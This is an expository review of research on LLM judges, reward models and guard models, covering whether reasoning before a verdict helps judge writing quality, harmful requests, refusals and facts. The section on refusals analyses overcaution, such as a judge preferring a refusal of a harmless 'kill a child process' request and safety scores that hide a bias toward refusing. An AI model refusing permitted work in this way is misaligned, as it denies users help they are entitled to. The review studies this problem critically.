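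The fitted weights were stable for each judge, with a reliability of at least 0.91 between estimates from two halves of its data, but they differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. The weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation. A weighted sum also can't capture a quality that matters only for some prompts.

These results suggest why reasoning helps less with taste than with correctness. On the most influential correctness qualities, judges that picked different winners agreed much less, with 66.0% agreement on whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy. Reasoning can help a judge assess these qualities more accurately, for instance by redoing the calculation. Judges disagree less about most other qualities, so reasoning has less disagreement to resolve. How much each quality should count also depends on the reader. A prompt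 that asks for a workout plan doesn't reveal whether this user would trade some insight for more detail, and thinking longer can't supply that information.

Cao and colleagues kept each judge's perceptions fixed and used labelled examples from each source to learn new weights for that source. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was about 4 percentage points. Some of the other labels also come from benchmarks or AI judges, so not all of the gain concerns human taste.

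Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 66.7% to 68.1% when the prompt listed the six most influential qualities, and to 70.9% with learned weights for how much each one matters. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods worked equally well. The experiment did not compare judging with and without reasoning, so it can't show whether reasoning moves a judge's weights closer to readers' weights or further from them.

Models don't choose at random even when they have no good reason to prefer one option. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of numbers, baby names or fictional cities. The models picked the larger number 70–79% of the time, and most clearly favoured names that start with a vowel. Small changes to the wording of the question could strengthen or weaken such preferences. A model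 that judges matters of taste can therefore be highly consistent for reasons that no reader shares, so if reasoning makes it more consistent, that is weak evidence that its taste has improved.

### What would show harm

To show that reasoning harms judgments of taste, a study would need human preferences between pairs of answers where neither answer has faults. It could then test a judge with reasoning on and off, as for any other task, or compare two versions of a judge trained on the same preferences, one that reasons before judging and one that doesn't. Reasoning would have to change clearly more verdicts from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

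Equal accuracy in such a test shows only that reasoning brought no gain, and a small test can't rule out a modest loss. Suppose the two modes disagree on 20% of pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the gap is about √(0.2 / 1,000), or 1.4 points, so a true loss of 2 points could easily be mistaken for noise. With 4,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.7 points, and the test would usually detect the same loss.

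To test the proposed cause, a researcher could use the method from *JudgeProfile* to estimate how much weight a judge gives each quality with reasoning on and off, then compare both sets of weights with those of human readers. If reasoning raised the weights of qualities that are easy to state and moved the judge further from readers, that would be direct evidence of distortion.

### Judges trained on the same stories

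The best evidence of harm comes from Fein and colleagues, who trained three kinds of reward model on the same 43,827 pairs of stories, labeled by Reddit votes. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with similar totals. They also required the more popular story to be the newer one, so that its lead could not come from having had more time to collect votes, and balanced the pairs by length.

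On 2,480 new pairs, the best discriminative scorer and the best direct judge both reached about 78%. The reasoning judge, trained on explanations written by GPT-4.1, reached 72%, and larger base models raised this to at most 74%. The standard error of the six-point gap would be about 1.2 points even if the scores came from separate samples of pairs, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The direct judge matched the discriminative scorer, which suggests that the generative format did not cause the gap either.

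Poor explanations may have lowered the reasoning judge's accuracy. GPT-4.1 scored only 70.2% on this test when it judged the stories itself, so the reasoning judge was trained to imitate a model that was clearly worse than a direct judge trained on the votes. GPT-4.1's explanations may have been plausible accounts of literary quality that had little to do with what Reddit users enjoyed. The reasoning judge also gave a single verdict per pair instead of averaging over several chains of thought. The result is good evidence against training a judge of fiction on another model's explanations, but weaker evidence about a judge that learns its own reasoning from the votes through reinforcement learning.

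*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can write something before its verdict without becoming less accurate. Its judge first lists criteria for each prompt, such as atmosphere and a plot twist for a scary story, or warmth and brevity for a greeting card. After training on the LitBench pairs and some short greetings, the version based on Qwen3-8B scored 80.7% on LitBench, up from 68.8% before training.

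The results table labels these scores as agreement with other companies' models, but its baseline figures match the accuracies that Fein and colleagues measured against Reddit votes, so the scores are probably from the same test. The judge may beat the earlier models' 78% because its base model is newer. Wei and colleagues compare the judge with an untrained model, so we can't tell whether a version trained without the criteria would have done as well.

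Training on the right kind of preference seems to matter more than either choice. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 1,133 prompts with four stories each, so guessing scores 25%. Qwen3-8B scored 53.5% as a general judge. A discriminative scorer built from it and trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories scored 75.0%, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o and 56.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model. Most existing discriminative scorers got below 35%. Language models proposed many of the labels before people checked them, so the test may be biased towards language models' preferences.

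Even a well-trained reward model predicts people's taste only modestly well. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then showed readers the stories their reward model ranked highest and lowest. Readers chose the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41% of the time.

### WritingPreferenceBench

A benchmark of written work seems to give the opposite result. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty language models wrote the texts, which range from poems and fiction to speeches and product manuals. After removing texts with clear errors, trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The benchmark includes a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores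 differed by at least one point.

Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for correctness and length. The match in length can't be very close, because the standard deviation of length is 1,802 for the preferred English texts and 593 for the rejected ones. Closely matched pairs would give the two groups similar spreads. The annotators' scale measures skill as well as taste, since it separates publishable work from competent or formulaic work.

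Discriminative scorers averaged 52.7% on this benchmark, and general language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. The abstract contrasts these averages with 81.8% for reward models that reason, but that figure is a single model's English score. The abstract also suggests that judging subjective quality may require reasoning. The table gives accuracy in per cent for all seven reward models.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
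|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Discriminative scorer | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Discriminative scorer | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Discriminative scorer | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Discriminative scorer | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning judge | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning judge | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning judge | 81.8 | 73.3 |

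The three reasoning judges average 67.0% in English, where two of them do no better than RM-Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter scorer. The scorers' results may also contain a copying error, because AceMath-7B, which was built for maths, and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, a general scorer, have the same English results in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the other. Leaving out one of the two rows would raise the scorers' overall average only from 52.7% to 53.5%, so the error would hardly affect the main comparison.

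The most informative comparison is between the two RM-R1 judges with 7 billion parameters. Both reason before giving a verdict, but they started from different models and scored 25 points apart in English. The less accurate one started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained on long reasoning. Since both judges reason, the gap must come from the starting model, the training or a flaw in the test. The more accurate judge, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, also leads every general language model by at least 13 points in English, an exceptional result that needs replication.

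Ying and colleagues report almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy among the 14 general language models (r = 0.08). Claude 4 Opus with thinking scored 61.0% in English and o3 scored 48.1%, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which they classify as a standard model, scored 68.7%. But they also classify DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as standard models, although both reason at length. They also asked every judge to justify its choice. If the correlation rests on 14 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.59, so it is compatible with considerable benefit or harm.

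On the 600 Chinese pairs, o3 scored 42.0%, about four standard errors below chance. Random errors would leave a judge near 50%, so o3 must have favoured something that the annotators tended to mark down. This is what one would expect if o3 weighted the qualities of a response differently from the annotators, and reasoning more carefully with the same weighting would not fix it.

The study also reports huge differences in accuracy between genres, but these are often based on very few texts. For example, AceMath-7B's 18.2% accuracy on Chinese poetry seems to be 2 correct verdicts out of 11.

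WritingPreferenceBench supports the claim that reward models with high scores on older benchmarks can be poor judges of writing. It provides no evidence that reasoning would improve their judgments, because it does not test any model both with and without reasoning.

### HelpSteer3-Preference

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained discriminative and generative reward models on the same human preferences. The dataset has more than 40,000 pairs of chatbot answers, covering general requests, science, code and 13 languages other than English. Three to five people judged each pair. The generative models write a critique before giving a score. This table shows accuracy on RM-Bench after training on different data. The discriminative scorer is listed first and the generative model, using a single critique, second.

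| Training data | Chat | Math | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of HelpSteer3 | 73.6 / 73.7 | 82.7 / 91.4 | 66.1 / 75.0 | 91.4 / 90.6 |
| English part | 75.4 / 73.6 | 84.5 / 92.7 | 69.3 / 74.7 | 90.4 / 90.4 |
| Multilingual part | 86.2 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 91.9 | 66.8 / 74.7 | 94.1 / 92.9 |
| HelpSteer2 (older data) | 77.6 / 69.9 | 74.1 / 91.2 | 63.7 / 73.9 | 93.8 / 92.0 |

The generative model leads in maths and code in every row. In Chat, the two are level in the first row and the scorer leads in the others, by up to 9 points. This fits the idea that reasoning helps with correctness and does little for chat, but the experiment can't establish it because the two kinds of model have different bases. The scorers start from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the generative models start from Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a smaller model that could already reason. Wang, Zeng and colleagues first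 tried to build the generative model from the scorers' base model, without success. The generative model's lead in maths may therefore be due in large part to its base model.

The Chat column is also weak evidence about taste, because RM-Bench's Chat category tests factual correctness. The training data leaves out many matters of taste, because Wang, Zeng and colleagues dropped outlying votes and then removed pairs on which the annotators still disagreed strongly. A better test of taste would hold back some of these disputed pairs and compare both kinds of reward model on them.

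The experiment does show that training data can strongly affect which answers a scorer prefers. When both answers were short, the scorer trained on the English part preferred the correct one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer. For the scorer trained on the multilingual part, the figure fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Both scorers had the same base model and neither wrote reasoning, so the difference in how much length affected them must come from the preferences they were trained on.

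## Judging harmful requests and refusals

Whether a refusal is the better answer to a request that may be dangerous depends on a policy about what the model should help with. A judge can't work out that policy by reasoning, but a company can write it into the prompt, which is much harder to do for matters of taste.

### Three judgments in one comparison

A judge comparing a refusal with a helpful answer has to decide whether the request is harmful, whether the answer gives harmful help, and whether a refusal was called for. Two invented pairs show that answering one of these questions doesn't always answer the others.

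A user asks for a text message that appears to come from his grandmother's bank and gets her to send her PIN. An answer that declines because this is fraud is better than one that writes the message.

Another user asks how to kill a frozen child process, which is a program that another program started. One answer gives the command, and the other refuses to discuss harming children. Here the answer with the command is better, and a judge that prefers the refusal has rewarded an over-refusal.

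| Request | Answer | Is the request harmful? | Does the answer give harmful help? | Was a refusal called for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bank message | Declines | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fake bank message | Writes it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen child process | Gives the command | No | No | No |
| Frozen child process | Declines | No | No | No |

The middle judgment can't show which answer in the second pair is better, since neither answer to the child-process question is harmful. Complying with a harmful request also isn't always harmful. A model could agree to help with the bank message but write only a warning about such scams.

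Accuracy should be reported separately for pairs where the cautious response is better and pairs that test for over-refusal, because an overall score can hide a bias toward refusing. In RewardBench's Safety category, about two thirds of the pairs are of the first kind. A judge that gets 95% of those and 60% of the over-refusal pairs right scores 83% overall. A judge that gets 83% of each kind right has the same score, although only the first judge strongly favours refusals.

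### Giving the judge a policy

Suppose someone asks for a graphic description of a stab wound. A homework helper for children should probably decline, while an assistant for prosecutors should probably answer. Thinking longer about the request won't reveal which product received it, so a judge without a stated policy has to reason from whatever policy it learned in training.

Jayarao and colleagues tested this by adding a rubric, a written list of criteria, to the prompts of judges that did not reason before judging. Their safety rubrics define what a correct refusal contains, penalise answers that hedge or amplify harmful content, and cover needless refusals of safe requests. In another condition, they included seven example pairs with the correct verdicts in the prompt. The table gives percentage accuracy on RewardBench's Safety category.

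| Qwen3 model | Direct | With thinking | With a rubric | With seven examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.8 | 48.1 | 44.0 | 58.0 |
| 1.7B | 71.6 | 71.7 | 84.5 | 79.8 |
| 4B | 84.2 | 87.7 | 95.3 | 91.7 |

For the 4B model, the rubric removed about 70% of the errors, compared with 22% for thinking. The rubric also used less compute, 1.26 times as much as the direct judge, compared with 1.5 times for thinking. The seven examples, which convey a policy indirectly, did better than thinking at every model size but used more than seven times the compute.

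The order is reversed on maths and code, where thinking raised the 4B model's accuracy in the Reasoning category by 19 points, compared with 1.5 for the rubric and 2.1 for the examples. This is good evidence that these judges lacked a worked solution when judging maths and code, and lacked the policy when judging harmful requests and refusals.

The rubric didn't help the smallest model, although the paper states that rubrics did better across model sizes. A rubric helps only if the judge is capable enough to apply its criteria.

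The gains at 1.7B and 4B may also be larger than a company would see in practice. Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each subset of RewardBench, and within a safety subset the preferred answers are either nearly all refusals or nearly all compliant. A rubric written for harmless prompts that sound alarming can therefore nearly give away the answer. A deployed judge would need one policy for both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming, and would have to distinguish between them without a separate rubric for each. The published results also don't include a judge that reasons with the rubric in its prompt, so it's unclear whether the gains from reasoning and from the rubric are additive.

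### Guard models that reason

Much of the other evidence comes from guard models (or guardrails), which flag harmful requests and answers. They label one item at a time instead of comparing two answers, but they too can either reason first or judge directly.

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained several versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same labelled conversations. One version learned to output the labels directly. Another learned to write reasoning first, imitating explanations by DeepSeek-R1, which had seen the correct labels. A third learned from explanations cut to one sentence. A fourth learned to reason first or answer directly, depending on a marker in the prompt.

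The scores below are F1 for the harmful class, 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of flagged items that are harmful and R is the share of harmful items that the guard flags. The last column shows the fourth version with its reasoning switched off.

| Test | Direct | Reasoning | One sentence | Trained both ways, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine standard tests | 0.832 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.847 |
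| OpenAI Moderation, requests | 0.724 | 0.793 | 0.769 | 0.796 |
| XSTest, answers | 0.879 | 0.938 | 0.923 | 0.925 |
| Aegis 2.0, answers | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.805 | 0.812 |
| DynaGuardrail, custom policies | 0.871 | 0.876 | 0.876 | 0.877 |
| CoSApien, custom policies | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.837 | 0.832 |

Reasoning raises scores on the standard tests by less than one point on average. Sreedhar and colleagues emphasise larger gains on two harder sets, OpenAI Moderation and XSTest. Difficulty can't fully explain the difference, because the guard that judges without reasoning scored even lower on ToxicChat (0.717), where reasoning added less than a point.

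The last column suggests that the guard benefited mostly from learning from the explanations, and much less from writing its own before each verdict. With its reasoning off, the version trained both ways did at least as well on average as the one that always reasoned. It also avoided the extra time that reasoning takes, which was 171% per item for full reasoning and 35% for a single sentence.

The exception is CoSApien, whose policies can contradict those in the training data, for instance by allowing slurs in a game or graphic detail in a legal setting. On this benchmark, the version trained both ways scored 0.832 without reasoning and 0.865 with it, and one sentence of reasoning scored lower than full reasoning. Reasoning may help here because the guard has to check the request against an unfamiliar rule instead of applying the policies it was trained on. But when Sreedhar and colleagues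 repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-4B, reasoning raised the CoSApien score by only 0.019 and lowered the DynaGuardrail score by 0.014. Reasoning plausibly helps with new policies, but this is not yet well established.

A similar comparison found no gain. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained Llama-3.2-1B on about 127,000 examples, once with reasoning before the labels and once with the labels alone. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Na argues that most moderation is a short labelling task with no intermediate steps, and expects reasoning to help when a policy has several steps or rules that interact. CoSApien fits that prediction reasonably well.

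Reasoning may also matter more for judging requests than for judging answers, because a short request can leave the user's intent unclear, while harmful help is usually visible in the answer. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares a 3-billion-parameter guard that reasons first with a 2-billion-parameter guard that judges directly. The direct guard scored slightly higher on answers (77.3 against 76.6) but lower on requests (75.9 against 78.7). Most of the gap on requests came from those that consisted of an image, and the gap on text requests was only one point. The guards have different base models, so this is weak evidence about reasoning.

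Models can also reason without writing text. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard model that reasons in internal vectors. In six of nine tests of request classification, it beat the text-writing guard model it was trained from.

### Thresholds and operating points

A judge that picks the better of two answers needs no threshold. A judge that blocks requests, or vetoes an answer regardless of its other merits, does. It gives each item a score between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the score at which it raises an alarm. Two rates describe the result:

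False-alarm rate = harmless items flagged / all harmless items

Recall = harmful items flagged / all harmful items

An operating point is a threshold together with the two rates it produces. Suppose that a direct judge and a reasoning judge each score 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests, with these invented results:

| Flag scores of at least | Direct: harmless flagged | Direct: harmful flagged | Reasoning: harmless flagged | Reasoning: harmful flagged |
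|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150 | 700 | 100 | 750 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 400 | 70 | 720 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 120 | 40 | 600 |
| 0.999 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 150 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the reasoning judge is better in both respects. Its accuracy is (900 + 750) / 2,000 = 82.5%, compared with 77.5% for the direct judge. If the developer will tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless requests (10 of them), the direct judge meets that limit at a threshold of 0.9 and catches 400 harmful requests. The reasoning judge meets it only at 0.999, where it catches 150.

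### Higher accuracy, lower recall

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models by running each one with and without reasoning on two tasks. In safety detection, the model decides whether a request or an answer is unsafe. In hallucination detection, it decides whether a supplied document supports an answer. The score is the probability the model gives to the alarm label, such as "Unsafe", after any reasoning. Each cell of the table shows the percentage with reasoning, then the percentage without it.

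| Model and task | Accuracy | Recall at 1% false alarms | Recall at 3% | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B trained as a guard, safety | 80.6 / 76.9 | 13.8 / 40.0 | 32.2 / 54.8 | 46.0 / 62.6 |
| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.6 / 80.4 | 8.1 / 31.7 | 27.3 / 52.2 | 40.2 / 59.1 |
| Lynx-8B, hallucination | 83.0 / 71.9 | 35.4 / 46.5 | 53.0 / 53.8 | 60.5 / 59.0 |
| QwQ-32B, hallucination | 85.8 / 81.4 | 39.2 / 51.8 | 62.0 / 61.6 | 69.1 / 65.6 |

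A hypothetical service that gets a million requests, 10,000 of them harmful, shows what the first row could mean in use. At its default threshold, the reasoning guard had an average false-alarm rate of 15.3% and a recall of 76.9%, so it would catch about 7,700 harmful requests but also flag about 151,000 harmless ones, or roughly 20 for every harmful one caught. If the service limited false alarms to 1%, it would flag at most 9,900 harmless requests, and the guard would catch about 1,400 harmful ones with reasoning and 4,000 without. These rates are averages over test sets, so a real service would see different numbers.

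In safety detection, all nine models had lower average recall at a 1% false alarm rate when they reasoned. Reasoning improved accuracy less consistently, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and the untrained Llama-3-8B were less accurate on safety when they reasoned.

The trained Llama guard's gain of 3.7 points from reasoning also partly reflects a drop in its accuracy without reasoning, which fell from 80.0% to 76.9% after training on examples that contained reasoning. The untrained model judging directly was therefore almost as accurate as the trained guard with reasoning. Na trained a separate model for direct verdicts and found that reasoning made no difference to F1.

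In hallucination detection, reasoning's disadvantage disappears quickly as the limit on false alarms loosens. At 5% false alarms, Lynx-8B has slightly higher recall with reasoning than without. On some sets, reasoning helps even at 1%. At that limit, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the unsupported answers in CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, with reasoning and 26.6% without. It made few false alarms on that set even at the default threshold (2.4%), so the stricter limit reduced its recall less. A tester therefore can't assume that direct verdicts work better whenever false alarms must be rare, and should measure recall at the intended limit on data like those the judge will evaluate.

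### Why the scores go to extremes

Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning pushes scores towards 0 and 1, even when the verdict is wrong. They interrupted the reasoning after each token and measured the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless request, this probability started at 9% and ended at 99%. The average over many false alarms rose steadily as the reasoning went on.

That average covers only cases that ended as false alarms, so it was bound to be high by the end. It can't show that reasoning generally makes a judge more suspicious of harmless requests, and another of the paper's results suggests the opposite. Without reasoning, the untrained Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless items. Reasoning corrected 705 of these and added 63 new false alarms, leaving 453. Reasoning can thus remove most false alarms and still lower recall at a strict limit if the remaining ones score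 as high as the clearest harmful requests.

Reasoning does damage when it moves harmless items up among the harmful ones, or gives so many items practically the same score that no threshold can separate them. If it only pushed scores towards 0 or 1 and kept their order, the developer could move the threshold and get the same recall as before.

As with scoring stories, a single chain of thought likely hides the judge's uncertainty because the verdict follows reasoning that already argues for it. Training may make this worse, since guard models often learn from explanations written to support a known label, so their training data includes few examples of reasoning that ends in uncertainty.

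Averaging over several chains of reasoning would restore some of that uncertainty, but only if the chains disagree. In Na's text-only study, resampling the reasoning changed the majority verdict on about 5% of inputs. In Na's study of text and images, two chains from the reasoning guard disagreed on 2.5% of text inputs, and 99.8% of the guard's scores were practically 0 or 1. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

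Leaving out the reasoning doesn't guarantee useful scores, because direct classifiers can be overconfident too. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two strong guard models that classify directly, made relatively many wrong predictions with over 90% confidence.

Chegini and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Asking the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 worked badly. On safety, QwQ-32B's average recall at 1% false alarms was 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without, and it was zero on several sets. Stated scores are coarse, so many items tie.
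- Telling the model to flag a request only if it was at least 90% certain raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%. Direct verdicts still did better overall.
- Averaging the scores from both modes worked best. On CovidQA, it raised QwQ-32B's recall to 79.2%, above either mode alone. On safety, Qwen2.5-32B reached 33.0%, between its 24.1% with reasoning and 36.1% without, and its accuracy was slightly higher than in either mode.

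The average costs more than reasoning alone because the judge has to run twice, although the direct run is cheap.

### Refusals that a model settles early

If a judge's safety verdict is fixed before it starts to reason, most of the text it writes is unnecessary. The most detailed evidence for early decisions comes from models that answer requests rather than judge them. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on harmful requests and on harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse.

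A simple linear classifier was trained to predict whether a model would eventually refuse a request, using the model's internal state at the first token of its thinking. Given one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered, the classifier scored the refused request as the more likely refusal 84–95% of the time, depending on the model and the type of request. The first token itself predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the internal state.

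Later thinking might still change a decision that can be predicted early. To test this, Ri and colleagues cut the thinking off at various points and sampled eight final answers from each. If a share q of the answers are refusals, 4q(1 − q) measures how open the decision still is, from 0 when all the answers agree to 1 when they split evenly. After the first 20% of the thinking, the average was already below 0.2, which is the value for a single request when about 5% of its answers differ from the rest.

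The models' thinking often made the decision look more open than it was. In 15–34% of the thinking texts, the model switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but 71–92% of these switches had no significant effect on the final answer. Turning thinking on left the usual decision unchanged for 70–97% of requests. No model improved on both harmful and harmless requests, because GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both and the other three complied more with both.

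This applies to judges only indirectly. A model that answers requests has had a lot of training in when to refuse, and that training may trigger a decision as soon as the model reads the prompt. A judge instead evaluates existing answers and may have a rubric to apply. Ri and colleagues didn't test whether a model's early decision to refuse a request affects its verdict on someone else's answer.

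Na's results on guards are closer to the question, but resampling is an ambiguous test, because a judge that needed its reasoning but reasoned reliably would also reach the right verdict every time. Switching reasoning off is more informative, and its effect varies. It changed whether Qwen3-4B was right on about 9% of RewardBench's safety verdicts, and it more than doubled the untrained Llama-3-8B's false alarms, so some judges evidently do use their reasoning on safety. A developer could run Ri and colleagues' cut-off test on a judge to see how much of its reasoning it needs. If the verdicts hardly change after the first fifth, a short limit on reasoning would save most of the computation.

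## Judging factual claims without looking anything up

A company can write its refusal policy into the judge's prompt, but nobody knows in advance which facts the judge will need. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If one response correctly names Oasis and another names a different band, the judge can't tell which is right from the question and responses alone. It must have learned the fact in training, unless it can look it up, whereas a maths problem usually contains everything a judge needs to solve it.

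### A limit set by what the judge knows

Suppose that a judge with no outside sources knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses between the two responses on the rest. Then:

pairwise accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 2

If the judge knows 40% of the answers (k = 0.4), its accuracy is 70%. This stays the same however long it reasons, because reasoning about a fact it doesn't know only leads to another guess. To reach 90%, the judge would have to know 80% of the answers.

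The formula equals (1 + k)/2, which also gives the accuracy of a judge that checks open-ended maths answers by re-solving the problems. In maths, though, longer reasoning can often raise the share of problems the judge solves.

Reasoning can still find errors that are visible in the response itself. If a response says a war from 1912 to 1918 lasted eight years, a judge can reject the claim from the dates alone. Related facts can also help a judge that never learned who played at the Boardwalk, since it might have learned that the other band formed after the club had closed.

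Many factual questions need both knowledge and calculation. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) includes one about a company that leases telephones for two years from April 1, 2023, paying $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year. It asks how the lease affects the company's 2023 accounts under IFRS 16, an accounting standard that allows a simplified treatment for low-value leases. Under that treatment, the total of $21,000 is spread evenly, which comes to $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months of 2023. The company has paid only $3,000 by then, so it records another $4,875 as owed. A judge can check this arithmetic by reasoning, but if it doesn't know that the standard allows the simplified treatment, it may accept a response that applies the wrong rule, even though its arithmetic is correct.

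### Questions the judge cannot answer itself

Krumdick and colleagues used this kind of question to test whether judges can grade responses to questions they can't answer themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, after correcting its reference answers. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. A response with any error was marked incorrect. Five of the models then served as judges. They could reason before each verdict, and the majority of five verdicts counted.

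The table shows how well the judges agreed with the experts on pairs with one correct and one incorrect response, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). "Answered" means the judge had itself answered the question correctly, and "failed" means it had not.

| Judge | Answered, no reference | Failed, no reference | Answered, human reference | Failed, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
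| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

On questions they couldn't answer, four of the five judges did better than guessing, which would give a kappa close to 0 in the "failed, no reference" column. On evenly split pairs without ties, kappa is twice the accuracy minus one, so GPT-4o's 0.30 corresponds to an accuracy of about 65%. Partial knowledge may explain some of this. Another likely reason is that the two responses came from different models and often differed greatly in quality, so a judge could get some pairs right by choosing the one that looked more competent. When the judges graded one response at a time, which removes that comparison, kappa on the failed questions was between 0.03 and 0.18 for all five.

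The simple model also overestimates how well a judge does on questions it can answer. GPT-4o's kappa on those questions was only 0.46 when it graded single responses. A judge that knows the final answer can still miss errors in a long response, and the experts marked strictly.

A large gap remained between the two kinds of question even with a chain of thought and a vote over five attempts. Every judge could reason, so the experiment doesn't measure what reasoning adds. Some of the failures may have been mistakes in calculation, which a model trained to reason at length could avoid. The judges date from 2024, and newer models could probably answer more of these questions.

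Putting a correct answer in the prompt closes most of the gap, as expected if missing information causes it. GPT-4o's kappa on the failed questions rose from 0.30 to 0.83, and Phi-4's from −0.08 to 0.75. The questions were the same, so their difficulty alone can't explain the low scores without a reference. But a reference also makes the task easier by turning it into a comparison of two answers, so not all of the improvement comes from supplying the missing fact. Incorrect references make judging worse. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, references with planted errors lowered the judges' overall kappa from 0.46 to 0.21. Once a judge has the right answer, the amount of reasoning may hardly matter. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten reasoning models the verified answers to 600 questions from a very difficult test,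 Humanity's Last Exam. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and the choice between low and medium reasoning effort changed it by only about 0.1 points. That accuracy is probably somewhat inflated, because the judges' own consensus determined most of the labels. The study also had no condition without reasoning.

### Facts a model has stored but does not recall

The simple model treats k as fixed, but reasoning can raise it if the judge has learned a fact but doesn't recall it immediately. Two studies led by Google Research found that this happens often when models answer questions, although neither tested judges.

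Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the preceding text and had it fill in the fact without thinking. They then asked about the fact in four ways, without that text, and counted it as known only if the model was usually right on all four. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly 25–33% of them without thinking. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, compared with 5–20% of those that were not stored.

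In an example with invented numbers, a large judge has stored 95% of the relevant facts and recalls 65% directly. If thinking recovers half of the 30% that it has stored but doesn't recall directly, k rises from 0.65 to 0.80 and pairwise accuracy from 82.5% to 90%. A small judge has stored 20% and recalls 10% directly. With the same rate of recovery, k rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and accuracy from 55% to 57.5%. Real small models also fail to store many facts. Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters, compared with 23% at 27 billion.

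Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points on facts from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points on facts from popular ones. A strong judge might therefore gain most from reasoning about obscure facts, as long as it has learned them.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps when a question has no steps to work through. One reason is that it brings up related facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the researchers added the facts from its list to the prompt, except the one that gave away the answer. When they added meaningless text of a similar length instead, it named the seventh king.

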